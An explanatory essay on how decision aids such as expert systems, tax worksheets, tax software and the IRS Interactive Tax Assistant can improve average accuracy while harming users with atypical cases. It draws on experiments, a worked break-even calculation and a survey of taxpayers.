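# Decision aids that help with typical cases and hurt with unusual ones

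## How an aid can raise average accuracy and still do harm

A decision aid is a form, checklist, program or assistant that structures a decision or recommends an answer while a person remains responsible for it. Payroll clerks, tax preparers, auditors, flight dispatchers and doctors use them. A good aid prevents many mistakes on ordinary cases. But when a case has a feature that the aid's builders left out, the user may do worse than with no aid. Such cases are usually a minority, so average accuracy can rise even when accuracy on them falls.

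An expert system is a decision aid that applies stored rules or expert knowledge to the facts of a case and returns a conclusion. One of the best known is MYCIN, which McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert System Need Common Sense*, describes as a program for advising physicians on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. It prompted the user for symptoms, laboratory results and suspected sites of infection, and then recommended a course of antibiotics. Other aids are much simpler. A paper checklist, for example, does no reasoning. Aids also differ in restrictiveness, the degree to which they limit the steps a user can take or the items a user can enter. A critiquing system is at the permissive end because it lets the person work first and comments only when it detects a possible error.

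A structured task has known steps and an answer that someone can check against rules or established facts. The term comes from management research, where Gorry and Morton (1971), in *A Framework for Management Information Systems*, used "structured" for what the economist Herbert Simon had called programmed decisions, meaning repetitive decisions with a definite procedure. Their example is reordering stock when demand, delivery times and costs are all known. Here, whether the answer can be checked matters more than whether the task repeats. Working out an employee's holiday pay is a structured task even if the employee has a very strange contract. The aid may fail on that contract, but the rules still determine the right amount, so both the aid's answer and the user's can be checked.

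### Why builders start with the common cases

An aid's coverage is the set of cases that it handles correctly when its user enters the facts correctly. Extending coverage is slow. In *Research on Expert Systems*, Buchanan (1981) cited AI researcher Donald Michie's estimate that one system's knowledge base grew by about two rules a week, once people had found and corrected the errors. MYCIN's 450 rules took two years. INTERNIST, a diagnostic program, covered about 30% of internal medicine only after a leading internist and several colleagues had worked on it for more than ten years. Buchanan concluded that an expert system of the time could cover no more than "a narrow slice of a domain".

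Companies had more money but met the same difficulty. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, describe XCON, which the Digital Equipment Corporation used to check and complete customers' orders for computers. Expanding it from about 700 rules to 3,500 took over 50 person-years, after which it configured more than 97% of the orders for one line of machines. Tools have improved since then, but Beck, Farkas and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-aids for non-expert decision makers*, still count each extra variable as an added expense in developing, using and later modifying an aid.

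Builders also need examples to work from, and rare problems supply few. Bobrow and colleagues warned that test cases are hard to get for a problem that turns up once every six months, and they recommended the technology for tasks that are "fairly routine and mundane". They also observed that experts use specialised shortcuts in common cases and tend to reason from fundamentals only in difficult and unusual ones. A builder who watches an expert deal with ordinary cases will therefore collect the shortcuts, but may never see the reasoning that tells the expert when a shortcut fails.

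 Bobrow and colleagues noted as well that the rules in such systems often do not record the limits of the knowledge they express.

Some gaps in an aid exist because its designers could not foresee a situation. Doctors came to understand Legionnaires' disease only after MYCIN was finished, so the program had no rules for the bacterium that causes it. *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith et al., 1997) lists unforeseen scenarios and deliberate simplification among four sources of such gaps. Leaving something out is often sensible, but that depends on how many cases are affected and what happens to the user in those cases.

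### Typical and atypical cases

A case is typical for a particular aid if the aid correctly handles every feature that affects the answer, and atypical if the aid omits or mishandles at least one. This definition doesn't depend on how common the case is. For example, a program that calculates holiday pay might have a single box for weekly hours. Few employees start work on 29 February, but such a case is typical if the program's calendar handles the date correctly. An employee whose hours change every week is atypical because the box can't record varying hours, even though half the staff in a restaurant may work that way.

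Aids tend to handle rare cases poorly, since builders spend their effort on the cases they see most. But when an aid moves to a new workplace, the cases it handles poorly may be common there. The same holiday pay program might work well for years in an insurance office and fail for half the staff of a restaurant.

Brittleness is a sharp fall in the quality of an aid's output outside its coverage, often without warning. McCarthy's account of MYCIN shows why the warning matters. The program scored as well as specialists, and better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, when it was used as intended. If a user entered the name of a bacterium it did not know, it replied "unrecognized response", so the physician at least knew to look elsewhere. But if a user entered that the patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing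 else. McCarthy wrote that the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before that.

### Aid errors, user errors and harm

An aid can get a case wrong without doing harm. Showing harm takes two further steps, and much of the literature omits the last one.

Suppose the program returns the wrong holiday pay for the restaurant worker, which is an aid error. The clerk may notice and correctly work out the amount by hand. If the clerk accepts the wrong figure, that is a user error as well. Even then, the aid may have done no harm, because the clerk might have got the amount wrong without it. An aid harms a person when they do worse with it than they would have done alone.

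By this standard, the cholera example shows only that the aid made an error. McCarthy himself expected the physician to know that the diarrhoea needed treatment and to look elsewhere for how to treat it, which is a plausible guess about physicians.

Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) formally define this comparison in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*. They study an aid that narrows a list of possible answers and requires the user to choose from what remains. This helps on many cases because the user has fewer wrong answers to pick. But if the shortened list omits the right answer, a person who would have found it alone will now get the case wrong. The aid can do harm only on cases that the person would have got right unaided. Using human predictions from two earlier experiments, Straitouri and colleagues found a trade-off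 between average accuracy and harm, so the most accurate setting of such an aid may not be the least harmful.

People can disagree about which baseline to use when judging harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) discusses an automated system that reads brain scans more accurately than people do overall, but misses an operable tumour that a human would probably have caught. The hospital might reply that using the system is the best policy, and that the outcome should be compared only with others possible under that policy. This reply is less convincing for a decision aid, because a person is still present and responsible, so what that person would have decided alone is a real alternative.

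A person can't see the same case for the first time both with and without the aid, so researchers compare aided users with a control group that does the same cases unaided. Many otherwise striking results are unconvincing because they lack this control group. If aided users get 90% of ordinary cases right and 20% of odd ones, the aid may be causing the errors on the odd cases, or those cases may simply be hard. Researchers can tell which only if they know how unaided people score on the odd cases.

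The aid's accuracy on its own is also no substitute for this comparison. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) sets out a method for comparing a human alone, a human with an aid, and the aid alone. The paper applies it to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw a risk assessment for a randomly selected subset of bail hearings. The judge agreed with the recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often when shown it, but the misclassification rate did not change. Bail is not a structured task, and bail decisions are harder to check than those in most structured tasks, because when a judge imposes cash bail, nobody learns what the arrested person would have done if released without it. A payroll office, by contrast, can work out the correct figure for every employee, whatever the clerk decided.

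Another way to learn the unaided answer is to ask for it before showing the advice. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) examines a set of predictions collected this way. People's first answers were strictly more accurate than the algorithm's 36% of the time, and in 32% of those cases, seeing the algorithm's answer made their final answer worse. That is roughly one in nine of all the predictions. The figure does not carry over to tax or payroll, where rules determine the answer, but it does show people giving up a better answer of their own.

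Whether an aid's error causes harm depends largely on the user's discrimination, meaning the ability to accept the aid's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (Lehner, Mullin and Cohen, 2013) uses a simple probability model to show that, without this ability, a person who weighs the advice of an aid more accurate than they are can end up less accurate than they would be without it. This failure is usually called over-reliance, which means accepting an aid's output, or considering only what it covers, when one's own judgment would have done better. A clerk can over-rely even on a form that makes no recommendation, by never considering a fact that the form has no box for.

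### A worked example

In an invented example, an office handles 1,000 cases, 90% of them typical. The aid raises accuracy on typical cases from 60% to 90% but lowers accuracy on atypical cases from 50% to 20%.

| Cases | Number | Right without the aid | Right with the aid |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Typical | 900 | 540 (60%) | 810 (90%) |
| Atypical | 100 | 50 (50%) | 20 (20%) |
| All | 1,000 | 590 (59%) | 830 (83%) |

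The office makes 240 fewer mistakes with the aid, so a manager who sees only the bottom row will be pleased, and rightly so if every error is equally harmful. But people with atypical cases now get a correct decision only 20% of the time, down from 50%.

The drop from 50 to 20 is also a net figure. At least 30 atypical cases went from right to wrong, and as many as 50 did if the 20 correct answers with the aid all came on cases that the staff would have missed alone. Staff working alone might also have avoided some or all of the 90 remaining errors on typical cases. Across the office, the aid therefore turned between 30 and 140 right decisions wrong and corrected between 270 and 380 others. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) similarly divides the expected value of any action into a benefit and a harm, both measured against some default action.

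How large must the atypical share be before the aid does more damage than good? Call that share *s*. Let *g* be the gain in accuracy on typical cases, *d* the drop on atypical cases, and *k* the cost of an atypical error relative to a typical one. The aid breaks even when the gain, weighted by the typical share, equals the loss, weighted by the atypical share and its cost:

(1 − *s*) × *g* = *s* × *k* × *d*

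Solving for *s* gives:

*s* = *g* / (*g* + *k* × *d*)

In the example, *g* and *d* are both 0.30. If all errors are equally harmful, *k* is 1 and the break-even share is 50%, far above the actual 10%. If an atypical error is ten times as harmful as a typical one, the break-even share falls to 0.30 / 3.30, or about 9%. That is below the actual 10%, so the aid now does more harm than good, though its accuracy is unchanged. If each typical error counts as one unit of harm and each atypical error as ten, the office's errors add up to 860 units without the aid (360 typical and 50 atypical errors) and 890 with it (90 typical and 80 atypical).

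The factor of ten is an assumption, and errors in unusual cases don't necessarily do more harm than others. A restaurant worker with irregular hours who loses £50 of holiday pay is no worse off than an office worker who loses £50. But in medicine or flight planning, the unusual cases may well be the dangerous ones, so an average that counts every error equally could be badly misleading.

The formula is just as sensitive to the size of the drop. If users recognised every atypical case and ignored the aid, *d* would be zero and no share of atypical cases could make the aid harmful, however wrong its output. If the aid raised typical accuracy by only 10 points, with everything else unchanged, the break-even share with equal costs would be 25%. To use the formula, an office therefore has to measure accuracy with and without the aid, separately for typical and atypical cases, and an ordinary trial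 may be too small for that. In a random sample of 100 cases from this office, about ten would be atypical. Staff would get about five of those right alone and two with the aid, and chance could easily produce that difference.

<!-- Editor's correction: in the paragraph on test cases, "another observation that seems to me-too obvious to experts and easy for everyone else to miss" is a slip; read "another observation". -->

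## Tax calculation and similar laboratory experiments

An ordinary office may see too few unusual cases to measure how an aid affects them. In a laboratory experiment, the researcher can give everyone the same unusual case and randomly choose who gets the aid. Tax suits such experiments well because the rules determine the correct amount, university tax courses have many volunteers who know a little about the subject, and people use the aids (worksheets and return-preparation software) every day outside the laboratory.

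### A worksheet with no line for capital gains

An invented tax system taxes income at 10% up to 10,000 and at 20% above that, except for capital gains (profits from selling assets such as shares), which are taxed at a flat 10%. A taxpayer with 30,000 in wages and 10,000 in gains owes 1,000 on the first 10,000 of wages, 4,000 on the remaining 20,000, and 1,000 on the gains. The correct total is 6,000.

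The tax office gives its clerks this worksheet:

1. Add up all income.
2. Take 10% of the first 10,000.
3. Take 20% of everything above 10,000.
4. Add lines 2 and 3.

Anyone with only wages gets the right bill. For this taxpayer, line 1 comes to 40,000, line 2 to 1,000 and line 3 to 6,000, which gives a bill of 7,000. That is 1,000 too much, even though the clerk followed every instruction and did every sum correctly.

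The worksheet still gives the right tax for some people with gains. Someone with 5,000 in wages and 5,000 in gains owes 1,000 by either method, because none of the income is above 10,000. With 8,000 in wages and 4,000 in gains, the right tax is 1,200, but the worksheet gives 1,400. The overcharge is always 10% of the part of the gains included in line 3. An office that tested the worksheet on low earners with small gains could therefore get a run of correct answers and wrongly conclude that it handles gains correctly.

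Such a worksheet may once have been correct. *Tax Based Expert Systems* points out that building a system from experts' rules assumes that the knowledge behind them stays fairly stable. If parliament introduced the flat rate on gains last year, a worksheet from the year before would have this fault.

A note at the bottom warning that the worksheet does not cover capital gains may help less than expected, because the clerk still has to spot the gains among the taxpayer's papers, know the flat rate, and know where in the calculation to make the correction. The correct method is to leave the gains out of line 1, which gives a tax of 5,000 on the wages, and then add 1,000 for the gains, for a total of 6,000. A clerk who completes the worksheet as usual and then adds 10% of the gains gets 8,000, which is further from the correct amount than the uncorrected answer of 7,000.

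The worksheet does harm here only if the clerk, with just the rules to hand, would have remembered the flat rate.

### How passive use lets the error through

In *The Influence of Decision Aids on User Behavior*, Glover, Prawitt and Spilker (1997) suggest why a clerk might hand in the 7,000. They argue that a structured aid can lead relatively inexperienced people to work through a task mechanically, without becoming actively involved in it. They compare aided with unaided work to find out whether an aid that can be used without understanding the underlying concepts hinders learning them, and whether people rely on an aid even when they know it omits something relevant.

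In the invented office, the clerk could follow the worksheet and produce a figure without thinking about how the tax system works. The clerk would concentrate on finding, copying and adding amounts, which can be done correctly without considering what kind of income each amount is. The gains can be entered on line 1, so the clerk would have no leftover figure to wonder about. The total would look like any other tax bill, and the clerk would have no estimate of their own to compare it with.

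A clerk who starts from the rules has to decide which rate applies to which income before calculating anything. The clerk would notice the gains while making that decision, but the worksheet removes this step.

A clerk who never makes the decision also gets no practice at it, and may be no better at spotting gains after a year in the job. Glover and colleagues consider this important because inexperienced workers become experienced mainly by learning on the job.

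The paper compares aided with unaided work and considers users who know about the gap, both of which are the right approach for detecting harm. But its abstract gives no results for either question. The paper supports the mechanism as a serious hypothesis, and evidence for or against that hypothesis has to come from other experiments.

### Tax returns on paper and with software

In *The Role of Confidence in Tax Return Preparation*, Hageman (2010) asked 114 students to prepare a US tax return from a hypothetical family's papers. The family was a married couple with two dependents, wages, a small business, itemised deductions and a claim to the child tax credit. Seventy-five of the students were taking their first tax course and 39 were taking a graduate one. Hageman randomly assigned 56 students to use TurboTax, a commercial program that asks the user questions and fills in the return from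 the answers. The other 58 worked on paper, with the official instructions and a set of forms that included some the family did not need.

Of the students using the software, 41% made at least one error, compared with 79% of those working on paper. The average absolute error in the tax due was about $1,020 with the software and $4,690 on paper. Most of that improvement came from the first-course students, whose average error fell from about $6,260 to $1,260. The graduate-course students' average error fell from $924 to $597, which was not a statistically significant change.

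Hageman's experiment shows no overall harm. It was unlikely to show the harm that an incomplete worksheet does, because TurboTax covers child credits, small businesses and itemised deductions, which made the family a typical case for the program.

Hageman's main interest was confidence. Before starting, the students rated out of 100 how confident they were of preparing an accurate return by hand and with software. The first-course students averaged 53 for paper and 77 for software, and the graduate-course students averaged 70 and 81. The difference between the two classes was significant for paper but not for software. Beginners apparently expected the program to bring them close to the level of the more experienced students, but among those who used it, first-course students averaged 4.9 errors and graduate-course students 1.5.

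Afterwards, the students estimated how many errors they had made, and Hageman measured overconfidence as the actual number minus the estimate. On average, software users underestimated their errors by 1.9 and paper users by 1.2, a difference that chance could easily explain. Hageman then compared only the students who had made errors, 23 with software and 46 on paper. In this group, the software users were significantly more overconfident, and Hageman concluded that the program gives people who make mistakes a false sense of security.

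That may be true, but excluding the perfect returns weakens the comparison. Random assignment had made the two full groups similar. After the exclusion, most of the paper group remained, but only a minority of the software group did, and these were probably its weaker members. Hageman's averages imply that they made about nine errors each, compared with about six for the paper users who made errors. People who make more errors have more to underestimate, so some of the extra overconfidence could come from who was left in the comparison rather than from the software's effect on them.

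The same problem affects the list of errors, which Hageman also gives only for students who made at least one. Software users on that list look much worse on most items. Converting the percentages into head counts, and dividing by everyone in each group, gives a different impression:

| Error | Paper, of the 46 who erred | Software, of the 23 who erred | Paper, of all 58 | Software, of all 56 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
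| Child tax credit | 76% | 22% | 35 (60%) | 5 (9%) |
| Business expenses | 43% | 74% | 20 (34%) | 17 (30%) |
| Property tax deduction | 11% | 52% | 5 (9%) | 12 (21%) |
| Sales tax deduction | 15% | 52% | 7 (12%) | 12 (21%) |
| Charitable gifts | 13% | 35% | 6 (10%) | 8 (14%) |
| Mortgage interest deduction | 13% | 30% | 6 (10%) | 7 (13%) |
| Wages | 7% | 26% | 3 (5%) | 6 (11%) |
| Dependents left out | 0% | 13% | 0 (0%) | 3 (5%) |

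Many students wrongly entered the family's mortgage interest as a business expense, and Hageman suggests that the program's questions encouraged this. But across the full groups, errors on business expenses were about as common on paper. The software is more likely to have caused errors on the property tax deduction, which 12 software users got wrong, compared with five paper users. Even that difference could be due to chance, especially since it was picked out of eight comparisons.

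The table suggests that software changes the kind of error people make. It nearly eliminated mistakes with the child credit, which most of the paper users had miscalculated or forgotten, but more software users than paper users seem to have left things out. Hageman's explanation is that one wrong answer to the program's questions can affect several parts of the return. A user who fails to enter a child, for instance, loses both the dependent exemption and the credit, so the family overpays. The same few people may well have made several of the omissions in the table.

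Hageman adapted the task from an experiment by Noga and Arnold (2002), and reports that they also found software more accurate than paper for both experienced and inexperienced preparers. Noga and Arnold suspected that software might give people false confidence, and that people who weren't used to working by hand might be unable to do it. Hageman set out to test the first suspicion, with the uncertain result just described.

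Masselli, Ricketts, Arnold and Sutton (2002) studied prompts that tax software displays while the user works, such as notices about the risk of an audit. Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2022), in *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance*, summarise this work together with Noga and Arnold's. They report that novices made damaging decisions in response to certain prompts, while more experienced people took the prompts in without overreacting. Arnold and Sutton co-wrote the prompt study, so they know it well, but they also have a theory to defend. According to that theory, people are most at risk from a system with much more expertise than they have, because they can't tell when its output is unreasonable.

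The difference between novices and experienced users fits that theory. It does not establish that the prompt harmed novices, because it does not show what they would have entered without it. *CPAs vs. AI Tax Advisors* found in a randomised experiment that tax advice from AI chatbots influences people who prepare their own returns, which raises a similar question.

### Filling in the blanks without learning

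There is better evidence that aids weaken learning than that tax software causes extra errors. Sheely Heath (2008), in *Tax software versus paper return*, had students at a midwestern US university prepare a return either on paper or with software. The students working on paper reported more mental effort, and effort was a significant factor in whether students could draw inferences from what they had learned. Sheely Heath concluded that paper forms may teach the subject better. People buy tax software largely to save effort, so the lower effort is a drawback only if they will later need the understanding that more effort would have produced.

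Lichtenstein and MacGregor (1988; first issued in 1984), in *Structuring as an Aid to Performance in Base-Rate Problems*, tested more directly what people learn from a form. Their study did not involve tax, but one of the aids closely resembled a tax worksheet. Users followed 13 steps that specified which numbers to take from a problem, which boxes to write them in, and what to multiply, subtract and divide, with no explanation of why.

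In one of the problems, 15% of the light bulbs in a factory are defective. A scanner correctly classifies 80% of the good bulbs and 80% of the defective ones, and it has marked a particular bulb as defective. How likely is the bulb to be defective? Out of 1,000 bulbs, 150 are defective, and the scanner marks 120 of those. It also wrongly marks 170 of the 850 good ones. So 120 of the 290 marked bulbs are defective, or about 41%. Many people answer 80%, the scanner's accuracy, and ignore the base rate, which is the share of all bulbs that are defective. The other problem had the same structure but was about a screening test for dyslexia.

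Each of 305 volunteers did both problems, in either order, with two unrelated tasks in between. On the first problem, 76 people had the 13 steps, 102 had a tutorial that explained the method and the reasons for it, and 86 had only an instruction to list relevant factors. A control group of 41 had no aid. The volunteers did not know there would be a second problem, and they had no aid for it.

Without an aid, 9% of answers fell within ten percentage points of the correct one, compared with 38% with the 13 steps. When the people who had used the steps solved a second problem without them, only 3% of their answers were that close. Half of them gave the scanner's or the test's accuracy as their answer, as the control group tended to. Only one of the 29 people who had come close with the steps did so again without them.

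The result shows that the form did not help its users. The drop from 9% in the control group to 3% is not good evidence of harm, because it amounts to a handful of people, and Lichtenstein and MacGregor treat the two groups as equal. The tutorial did better, with 42% of answers close to correct on the first problem and 31% on the second. It took about half an hour, and its readers still made many mistakes. The most common, made by 38% of them, was putting the right numbers in the wrong cells of a table.

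The answers to the first problem are also good evidence of passive use. Of the people who followed the 13 steps, 22% arrived at an impossible probability, below zero or above one, while nobody in the control group did. A person who was thinking about light bulbs would surely have stopped at a probability of 30. Yet when the experimenters asked whether the result was a sensible answer, ten of the 17 people with an impossible one said that it was. People whose answers were about right were no more likely to call them sensible. More than half of those who followed the steps also made arithmetic errors, although the steps had told them to be careful with their arithmetic.

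If we count only right and wrong answers, probably few of these 17 people did worse than they would have alone, since most people without the aid also got the problem wrong. But some did much worse if the size of the error matters. An inspector who thinks that a marked bulb is 80% likely to be defective can act on that belief, though not very well, but can't use a probability of 30.

Poor learning could plausibly lead to errors on atypical cases. Rose (2002) found in *The effects of cognitive load on decision aid users* that heavy demands on attention interfere with learning from an aid, and that people who have not learned the full method for a complex problem use a simpler one that is wrong for it. Similarly, a clerk who has learned only the two tax bands would apply them to capital gains. But Lichtenstein and MacGregor's second problem was of the same kind as the first, so they showed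 that skill failed to develop but did not test performance on unusual cases.

People who already have a skill can also lose it. Sutton and colleagues describe a corporate finance operation that introduced a system for a tax planning task and discontinued it a few years later. The people who had once done the task could no longer do it by themselves. The classroom experiments don't show this kind of loss of existing skill. The loss became a practical problem only when the system was discontinued, but an atypical case would cause the same problem while the system was still running if the staff had to work out the answer without it.

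### When the same advice helps one problem and spoils another

The clearest harm appears in an experiment on a simpler kind of aid that directs people's attention to something they tend to neglect. Lichtenstein and MacGregor describe this experiment, in which Fischhoff and Bar-Hillel (1984) used a well-known taxi problem. In a city where 85% of the cabs are Blue and 15% are Green, a witness who is right 80% of the time says that a Green cab caused an accident. The probability that the cab was Green is 41%, and both the numbers and the answer are the same as in the light bulb problem.

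The aids drew attention to the share of Green cabs. With some, people said what they would answer if that share were all they knew. With others, people saw the problem three times, with the share at 2%, then 98%, then 15%. Both kinds moved the typical answer closer to the correct one.

Fischhoff and Bar-Hillel also tried the aids on two problems that looked similar but were best answered by ignoring the background figure. An invented example is a cab accident caught on clear colour film, where the number of Green cabs in the city no longer matters. The aids changed people's answers to these problems just as effectively, but made them worse than the answers people gave without an aid.

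This meets the strict test of harm and matches the pattern in the capital gains example. The aid corrects the common mistake of ignoring a figure, so it improves answers wherever that mistake is the main danger. On a problem where the figure should be ignored, the aid makes people's answers worse than they would have been without it. Lichtenstein and MacGregor argue that the aids did not improve people's thinking and only hinted at the kind of answer the experimenters wanted. On this account, people followed the hint whether or not it applied.

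Lichtenstein and MacGregor worried that their own tutorial might have the same effect. It did not teach when to avoid the method, and someone who has learned to solve base-rate problems may start to see them where there are none. People can therefore understand a procedure better without knowing its limits.

The taxi result also has limits as evidence about tax offices. It concerns only two similar-looking puzzles, and Lichtenstein and MacGregor report its direction but not its size. The aid was a hint about what to consider, not a form to fill in, and a clerk with a statute and a taxpayer's papers has more information than a student with a paragraph about taxis. Still, the result shows that an aid can harm people who were capable of a better answer, which the tax software experiments have not shown.

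### Noticing a fault and failing to correct for it

People in the taxi experiment had no sign that the aid could mislead them. In *Decision-aids for non-expert decision makers*, Beck and colleagues tested whether people correct for a fault they can see. They gave some participants an aid with a visible bias in its suggestions. The bias did not make the aid less informative, just as a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high still gives your weight if you subtract two. Participants made repeated decisions and learned the outcomes, so they had a chance to work out the correction.

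Participants with the biased aid noticed that something was wrong, and agreed with it much less than other participants agreed with an unbiased one. But they did not adjust for the bias, and their performance did not improve over time. Participants with the unbiased aid did better at first and then got worse, for reasons that are not obvious, even though they strongly agreed with its suggestions. Beck and colleagues conclude that non-experts do not learn from such an aid, which is reasonable at least for the biased group. But since the comparison is between a good aid and a flawed one, it does not show whether people with the flawed aid would have done better with no aid.

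In a Virginia Tech dissertation, *An Examination of Decision Aid Reliance in a Dynamic Environment*, participants predicted a factory's overhead costs with a program whose recommendations became inaccurate after conditions changed. They tended to over-rely on it. Feedback reduced the over-reliance, which is a more encouraging result than Beck and colleagues'. The timing of the recommendation also affected how much participants relied on the program, but their confidence in their own ability made no detectable difference. The program resembles a worksheet that was correct until the tax law changed, although cost prediction is less structured than tax calculation because no rule determines the answer in advance.

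*Understanding and attenuating decision bias in the use of model advice* recommends a "divide and conquer" strategy for using an aid that is known to be incomplete. The person leaves everything the model covers to the model and spends all their effort on what it leaves out. In the first of two studies, people did not do this. They gave extra weight to information the model had already used, which made their judgments worse. In the second study, performance improved as people came closer to the recommended strategy, and a combination of instruction and a feature in the aid encouraged them to adopt it.

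For the capital gains case, this means using the worksheet for the wages, where it is reliable, and working out the tax on the gains by hand. The clerk gets 5,000 from the worksheet and 1,000 from the hand calculation. The clerk has to know which income the worksheet was made for, but a first line that reads "Add up all income" hides this. Changing it to "Add up all wages", with a separate line for the tax on anything else, would prompt the clerk to decide which income belongs on the worksheet.

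## Automated tax answers for the public

The Interactive Tax Assistant is a decision aid on the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) website for the general public, most of whom will never read the tax code. A user picks a topic, such as medical and dental expenses, answers a fixed series of questions by choosing from menus or clicking yes or no, and receives a conclusion. Cauble (2026) reports in *Non-Experts' Impressions of Informal Tax Guidance* that people used it about 1.3 million times in the 2023 filing season.

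The tool grew out of a program for the IRS telephone helpline. An employee asked the caller the program's questions, entered the replies and passed on the answer. The public version removes the employee, who might have noticed something odd about a caller's case.

### How an unasked question changes the case

Suppose an aspiring model replaces her healthy teeth with artificial ones to improve her appearance. US law lets people deduct the cost of medical care from their taxable income, but not the cost of cosmetic procedures unless they correct a deformity caused by a birth abnormality, an injury or a disfiguring disease. Her procedure doesn't, so she can't deduct the cost.

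The Assistant's questions on medical expenses cover things such as the tax year, when the user paid, marital status and filing status. The user then finds the expense in a long alphabetical list. If she picks artificial teeth, the reply is "Your artificial teeth expenses are a qualified deductible expense", although no question covered why she wanted them.

A program of this kind can distinguish between two people only if they answer at least one question differently. The model and someone who lost their teeth in old age would give the same answers, so she gets the reply meant for the other person. She cannot enter her reason in the menus, and she may not know that it matters.

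The number of questions a tool asks may reassure the user. One person in Cauble's survey reasoned that if there were a catch about artificial teeth, the tool would have asked more about medical need.

### The case for and against simple answers

Law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky call this kind of explanation "simplexity", which means presenting complex law as if it were simple without simplifying the law itself. As Cauble recounts, they found many examples in IRS publications and in the Assistant, where the official text leaves out details, exceptions and caveats. Some omissions favour the taxpayer and others favour the government. Blank and Osofsky object partly on grounds of fairness, because people with a good adviser are more likely to hear about an exception, while people without one may follow the simple version and pay tax they don't owe.

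Most people need a short answer they can use. The IRS publication on medical and dental expenses is 27 pages long. Most people who look up artificial teeth have presumably lost some of their own, so a paragraph about cosmetic surgery would only risk confusing them. Cauble cites an experiment by Koch and Karlinsky in which accounting students read either a section of the tax code or a publisher's explanation of it. Those who read the explanation answered more questions correctly and took less time. Adding questions would also take users more time. The IRS already estimates 15 minutes for the medical topic, and some users would presumably give up if it took longer.

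### What 2,191 people took from the guidance

Cauble surveyed US adults online in October 2023 and reported the answers of 2,191 of them. Each read about a taxpayer called Alice in one of four situations, along with the guidance she had found. This guidance was either excerpts from an IRS publication, screenshots of the Assistant with Alice's answers filled in, or an invented helpline call that followed the Assistant's questions. Cauble randomly assigned people to the 12 combinations of situation and guidance, then asked what they thought the tax result was, why, and how confident they were.

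In one situation, Alice bought artificial teeth to help her modelling career. In another, she had her teeth whitened because chemotherapy had discoloured them. In a third, she won a refrigerator in a raffle and had the organisers send it to a friend. The prize still counts as her income, but the guidance includes an exception for people who refuse a prize. In the last, she had breathing difficulties and left town on her doctor's advice to escape wildfire smoke. Courts have disagreed about whether the cost of such trips is deductible, so she may or may not be able to deduct it.

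The table gives the share of people who reached a wrong or possibly wrong conclusion. It leaves out the helpline groups because a real caller could have asked follow-up questions.

| Situation | Wrong or possibly wrong conclusion | Publication | Assistant |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Raffle prize sent to a friend | Not income (wrong) | 43% | 29% |
| Artificial teeth for appearance | Deductible (wrong) | 47% | 91% |
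| Whitening after chemotherapy | Not deductible (possibly wrong) | 78% | 95% |
| Trip to escape smoke | Not deductible (possibly wrong) | 77% | 53% |

Each of the four differences is very unlikely to be due to chance. In the most striking case, artificial teeth, at least 44 in every 100 people got the answer wrong with the Assistant but would have got it right with the publication, which included the general rule on cosmetic surgery.

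Even so, nearly half of the publication's readers got the answer wrong. Many had read both passages and decided that a section specifically about artificial teeth must override a general one about cosmetic surgery. Courts often read contracts that way, but it gives the wrong result here. An exception in another part of a document may therefore help little, even when people read it.

For the raffle prize, it helped that the Assistant's reply opened with "The prize or award is taxable" and mentioned refused prizes only later. Alice hadn't refused hers, so the remark about refusal could only distract her. Someone who had refused a prize would need it, but the survey didn't include such a person.

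The Assistant did better on the trip, but some people may have reached a defensible answer by misreading one of its questions. It asked whether the trip was merely for a change of environment or general health, "even if the trip is made on the advice of a doctor". The IRS meant that a doctor's advice is not enough. Some people apparently thought it meant that a doctor's advice was required, and so that Alice's case was strong. Fourteen people answered yes, saw the reply that the trip was not deductible, and still concluded that it was. The same misreading would mislead a person whose doctor had simply recommended a holiday.

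The prize and artificial teeth questions allow a rough estimate of when short answers do more good than harm. Playing down a detail reduced errors by 14 percentage points where the detail was irrelevant, and omitting one increased them by 44 points where it mattered. If all errors are equally serious, the Assistant would do better than the publication as long as fewer than about 24% of its users needed the missing detail (14 / (14 + 44)). The two numbers come from different tax questions, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that the IRS could be right to give short answers on many topics.

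People had little sense of when they were wrong. Across the 12 groups, 53% to 75% of people with a wrong or possibly wrong answer were very or extremely confident in it, compared with 53% to 76% of the others. Cauble had suspected that the Assistant's tailored questions would make people more confident than the publication did, but found no such effect. On the trip question, people who thought the cost was not deductible were less confident with the Assistant than with the publication. A university degree made no significant difference to the error rate in any group.

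All 12 groups answered with guidance, so the survey can't directly show that people did worse with the Assistant than with no help. Cauble accepts that some people would have thought the refrigerator wasn't income regardless of what they read, and does not argue that IRS guidance does more harm than good overall.

On the question about artificial teeth, though, the Assistant very likely did harm. The question was essentially yes-or-no, so guessing at random would have been right 50% of the time, but only 9% of people with the Assistant answered correctly. For the Assistant to have done no harm on balance, at least 91% of people would have had to get the answer wrong without it. That's possible if almost everyone assumes that all dental work is deductible, but it seems unlikely.

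The survey may also have made the publication look better than it is, because participants saw the relevant excerpts, while a real taxpayer would have to find them in those 27 pages.

### Who pays for a wrong answer

Suppose Alice's deduction for artificial teeth wrongly lowers her taxable income by $10,000. If that income would have been taxed at 22%, she underpays by $2,200. The government bears the loss if the IRS never audits her, which is usually what happens because audits are rare. Cauble cites 2017 audit rates of 1% for returns that claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, and 0.3% for other returns.

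If the IRS audits her, Alice owes the $2,200 plus interest, and possibly a penalty. The Assistant's answer does not entitle her to keep the deduction. She may also have bought the teeth only because she expected to save on tax, and it's too late to change her mind.

She has limited protection against the penalty. A federal statute cancels penalties that result from an IRS employee's incorrect written advice, but only if the taxpayer asked for that advice in a specific written request. The Assistant's answers carry a disclaimer that they do not count as such advice, but the disclaimer only cites a section of the tax code, which few users will understand.

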